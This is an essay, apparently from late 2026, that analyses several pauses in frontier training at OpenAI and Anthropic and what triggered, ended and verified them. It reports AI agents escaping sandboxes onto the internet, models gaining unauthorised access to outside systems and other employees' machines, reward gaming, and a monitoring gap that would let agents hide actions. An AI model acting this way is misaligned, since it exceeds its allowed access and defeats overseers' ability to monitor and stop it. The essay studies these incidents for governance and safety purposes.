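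This was encouraging evidence about Astra, but the run OpenAI had delayed was for future versions. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That model may not have come from the delayed run, but the halt suggests that a good test result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

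*Path to Astra* also shows how closely OpenAI controlled the start and end of the process. In that post, the company announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. It found a gap in the configuration and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The queries were harmless, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, yet more than two hours passed before somebody stopped the run by hand.

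Under a rule OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. In September, the shutdown failed even though the monitoring worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

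OpenAI announced a new pause on Friday 25 September, citing the escape of 20 September. Some coverage linked the pause to incidents OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The new pause was broader than the summer one because it also covered evaluation and the internal use of the most capable models, which outsiders can hardly see.

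OpenAI described the condition for ending the pause in two ways. Hindustan Times reports that the pause would last until the company had resolved the flaw in the closed environment, which is fairly specific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which depends on the company's own confidence. OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

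Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. These let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

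One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers have since released a repaired version and published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm at least this part of OpenAI's evidence. The testing was evidently serious, but it can't show that few weaknesses remain. Suppose a system has 20 separate escape routes and testers have a 90% chance of finding each one. Even if the company repairs everything they find, the chance that no route is left is about 12%. Monitoring and a working shutdown are meant to stop an agent that uses a remaining route, so the repairs to the shutdown may have mattered more than the patches.

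OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the 22 days between the restart and the announcement, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought its most capable models were still on hold. This delay matters more than the length of the pause because a rival that had stopped on condition that OpenAI also stopped could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

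### What OpenAI's disclosure prompted at Anthropic

OpenAI's account of the July attack led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and disclosed this on 30 July. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

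Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the pauses that followed. The company stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. It also suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model trains on, together with their software and scoring rules.

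This was a loose version of the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. One company's disclosure led a rival to look for the same problem, find it and stop some of its work, although no agreement required this. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google revealed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google had reported the break-ins promptly, OpenAI and Anthropic could have checked their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

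Pausing evaluations is an odd precaution because it also cuts off evidence about what a model can do. If a company keeps training a model without testing its hacking abilities, the model could cross a danger threshold without the company knowing. Anthropic's halt was short enough to limit this risk, and the tests themselves had caused the harm. A longer pause would need to stop training first and continue testing in safer conditions.

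Anthropic resumed its evaluations once it had moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and built a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks escape attempts. Outside evaluators had to agree to new practices, under which they would normally cut off internet access, have the model try to break out under supervision before the real test, and confirm that each challenge is solvable, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. By 31 August most RL had also resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review or a better classifier.

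In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentator judged the RL pause smaller than OpenAI's. He also noted that Anthropic reported no case of a model compromising outside systems from its sandboxes, which does not mean that no model tried. He counts every attempt as a failure of alignment, even if the classifier blocks it. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to resume, because blocked attempts show what a model would do if the classifier failed.

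### An earlier freeze with a clearer test

Anthropic had already imposed a more precise restriction in April but continued training. The company was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them.

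More than 10% of the environments were flagged for problems during the freeze. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. This requirement is a much better condition for ending a pause than a company's confidence, because it applies to each environment separately and an environment can fail. Its weakness was that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

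Anthropic has some evidence that the training environments mattered. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's production models behaved much better. But those production models had caused the July incidents. Anthropic later admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and has since added tests that target the behaviour directly.

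OpenAI also based its new test on a past accident. Such tests are useful, but a company that relies on them to decide when to end a pause is mostly checking that it won't repeat its last failure.

### A delay without an accident

The pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern that one had occurred had prompted it. The company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and it delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it also reassigned more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run models.

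These transfers make the delay more useful than postponement alone because, in terms of Gan's model, they shift some effort from capability research to safety research instead of leaving it idle. Anthropic is also setting up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The exit condition is again vague. Anthropic could extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. The company will decide how much progress is enough. METR's embedded team should be able to see whether pretraining has begun and could report that Anthropic had missed its own standards, but it has no power to keep the pause in place.

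| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be Critical | An agent's escape onto the internet | Unauthorised access during cyber tests | No incident; a higher internal standard |
| What stopped | RL on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; riskier RL environments | Pretraining of the next model |
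| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | Presumably work on less capable models, and products | Lower-risk training, products | Safety work, and presumably work on existing models |
| Stated exit condition | New security rules for each workload; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Flaw resolved; confidence in additional safeguards | Better isolation and monitoring; manual review of some environments | Progress that satisfies the company |
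| Who outside could check | Two researchers, who reviewed the older monitoring system | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | METR, in a review still being planned when most work had resumed | METR's embedded team, in part |
| What restarted, and when | Most deployment-focused RL after two weeks; the largest run on 28 August; some small runs still on hold on 1 September | Training and internal use on 1 October; one model abandoned | Evaluations and most RL by 31 August | Planned for January 2027 |

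### What the written policies required

Neither company's policy gave reason to expect this record. In February, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause by adding the exception that applies if it loses its lead. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

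Yet both companies then paused. Anthropic's account of its summer measures doesn't mention any duty under its scaling policy. OpenAI's framework did have some effect. It requires stronger safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and the possibility that Astra was at that level slowed the work. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", though it decides for itself which systems those are, and it describes the August pause as an example.

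Three of the four pauses in the table followed an incident that the companies could hardly ignore, which suggests that accidents matter more than written pledges. However, none of them tested the exceptions in the companies' policies, because a pause of a few weeks doesn't force a company to choose between safety and its place in the market. An exception for a company that has lost its lead would matter in a pause of six months or a year, when a rival might release a better model before the work was finished.

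### Reversing a short pause

The pauses were easy to lift because the companies' chips were still running, their staff hadn't left and their partly trained models were saved. Anthropic could also reverse some training. In February it noticed that the model it was training had begun to game its rewards, for instance by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and lost three days' work.

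Even so, the companies couldn't lift a pause simply by deciding to. OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold for more than five weeks after the July shutdown because engineers had to rebuild the environment around it. OpenAI abandoned training of the model that escaped in September. These pauses were quick to reverse, but they weren't fully reversible in the sense of having a known cost and speed, because the companies couldn't have known at the start how long the repairs would take or what they would cost.

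The 2026 pauses are also poor evidence about a long pause. In a few weeks, few chips accumulate, investors don't have time to leave, and researchers don't lose their skill at training models. There was almost no danger of the pauses becoming permanent, because the people who could end them wanted to resume. The greater danger was resuming too early, and the September escape suggests that OpenAI may have done so.

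Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale raised this danger a few days after the escape. For her, the question was whether OpenAI would patch the fault and restart as soon as possible or find the root cause. OpenAI restarted 11 days after the escape, and that timing doesn't show which it did. It repaired much more than the original gap, but 11 days is a short time to learn why models keep trying to get out.

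### Who judged that it was safe

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, during the first pause. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards.

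The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, after both restarts. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They contributed evidence but had no say in when work resumed.

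OpenAI's earlier suspension of its model for long tasks shows why somebody else should judge the results. OpenAI says that the model, unlike its predecessors, kept looking for ways around its restrictions. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged all the misbehaviour it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines and, for no good reason, tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI may be right that this did little harm, but a reviewer who didn't want the model back in service might have graded it differently.

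Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reports. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to see the pause but said that details and follow-through would matter.

Neff's criticism is fair about who decides, but less fair about the content of the companies' posts. The posts describe embarrassing failures in enough detail for outsiders to find problems such as the gap between OpenAI's 30-minute rule and its two-hour shutdown. However, almost all of this information came out after the decisions it concerned, so it helped people judge the last restart but gave them little influence over the next one.

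### The cost of stopping alone

Both companies say that pausing alone puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it made the same complaint about the September pause. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

Outsiders can check little of this. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a trivial sum for a frontier company. The lost time is worth much more. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose about 12% of it by stopping completely for 11 days, and 46%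 by stopping for six weeks. A six-week stop would lose between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. The real losses should be smaller, since neither company stopped everything.

The safeguards that let work resume may delay it more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, every ten weeks of that work would take 12, a delay about as long as the August pause. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up for this, but so can a competitor that monitors less closely. A shared rule on when to pause would not remove that competitor's advantage unless it also set a standard for the safeguards.

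Nick Moës, executive director of the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, thinks a pause will last only if it covers the whole industry. He argues that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down and its rivals don't, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter urging government and industry to pace frontier development together.

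The companies have an interest in this argument, since it gives them a reason not to pause for longer. It also doesn't explain why each of them accepted the losses from pausing for several weeks when the danger was plain enough. And a pause can save money if it prevents another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the argument is sound for long pauses, because the losses add up and no single company can be sure that pausing will reduce the danger rather than leave another company to create it.

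The summer pauses also suggest that part of the problem is that companies don't know when their rivals have paused. OpenAI's largest run was on hold until 28 August, and Anthropic kept its riskier environments out of training for much of that month. The public learned of Anthropic's pause only on 31 August, after most of the work had restarted, so OpenAI may have feared losing ground to a rival that had also partly stopped. Anthropic wants any pacing across the industry to be "legible and verifiable". A modest first step would be for companies to promptly notify an independent body whenever they stop or restart a major run, which would reveal nothing about how they train their models.
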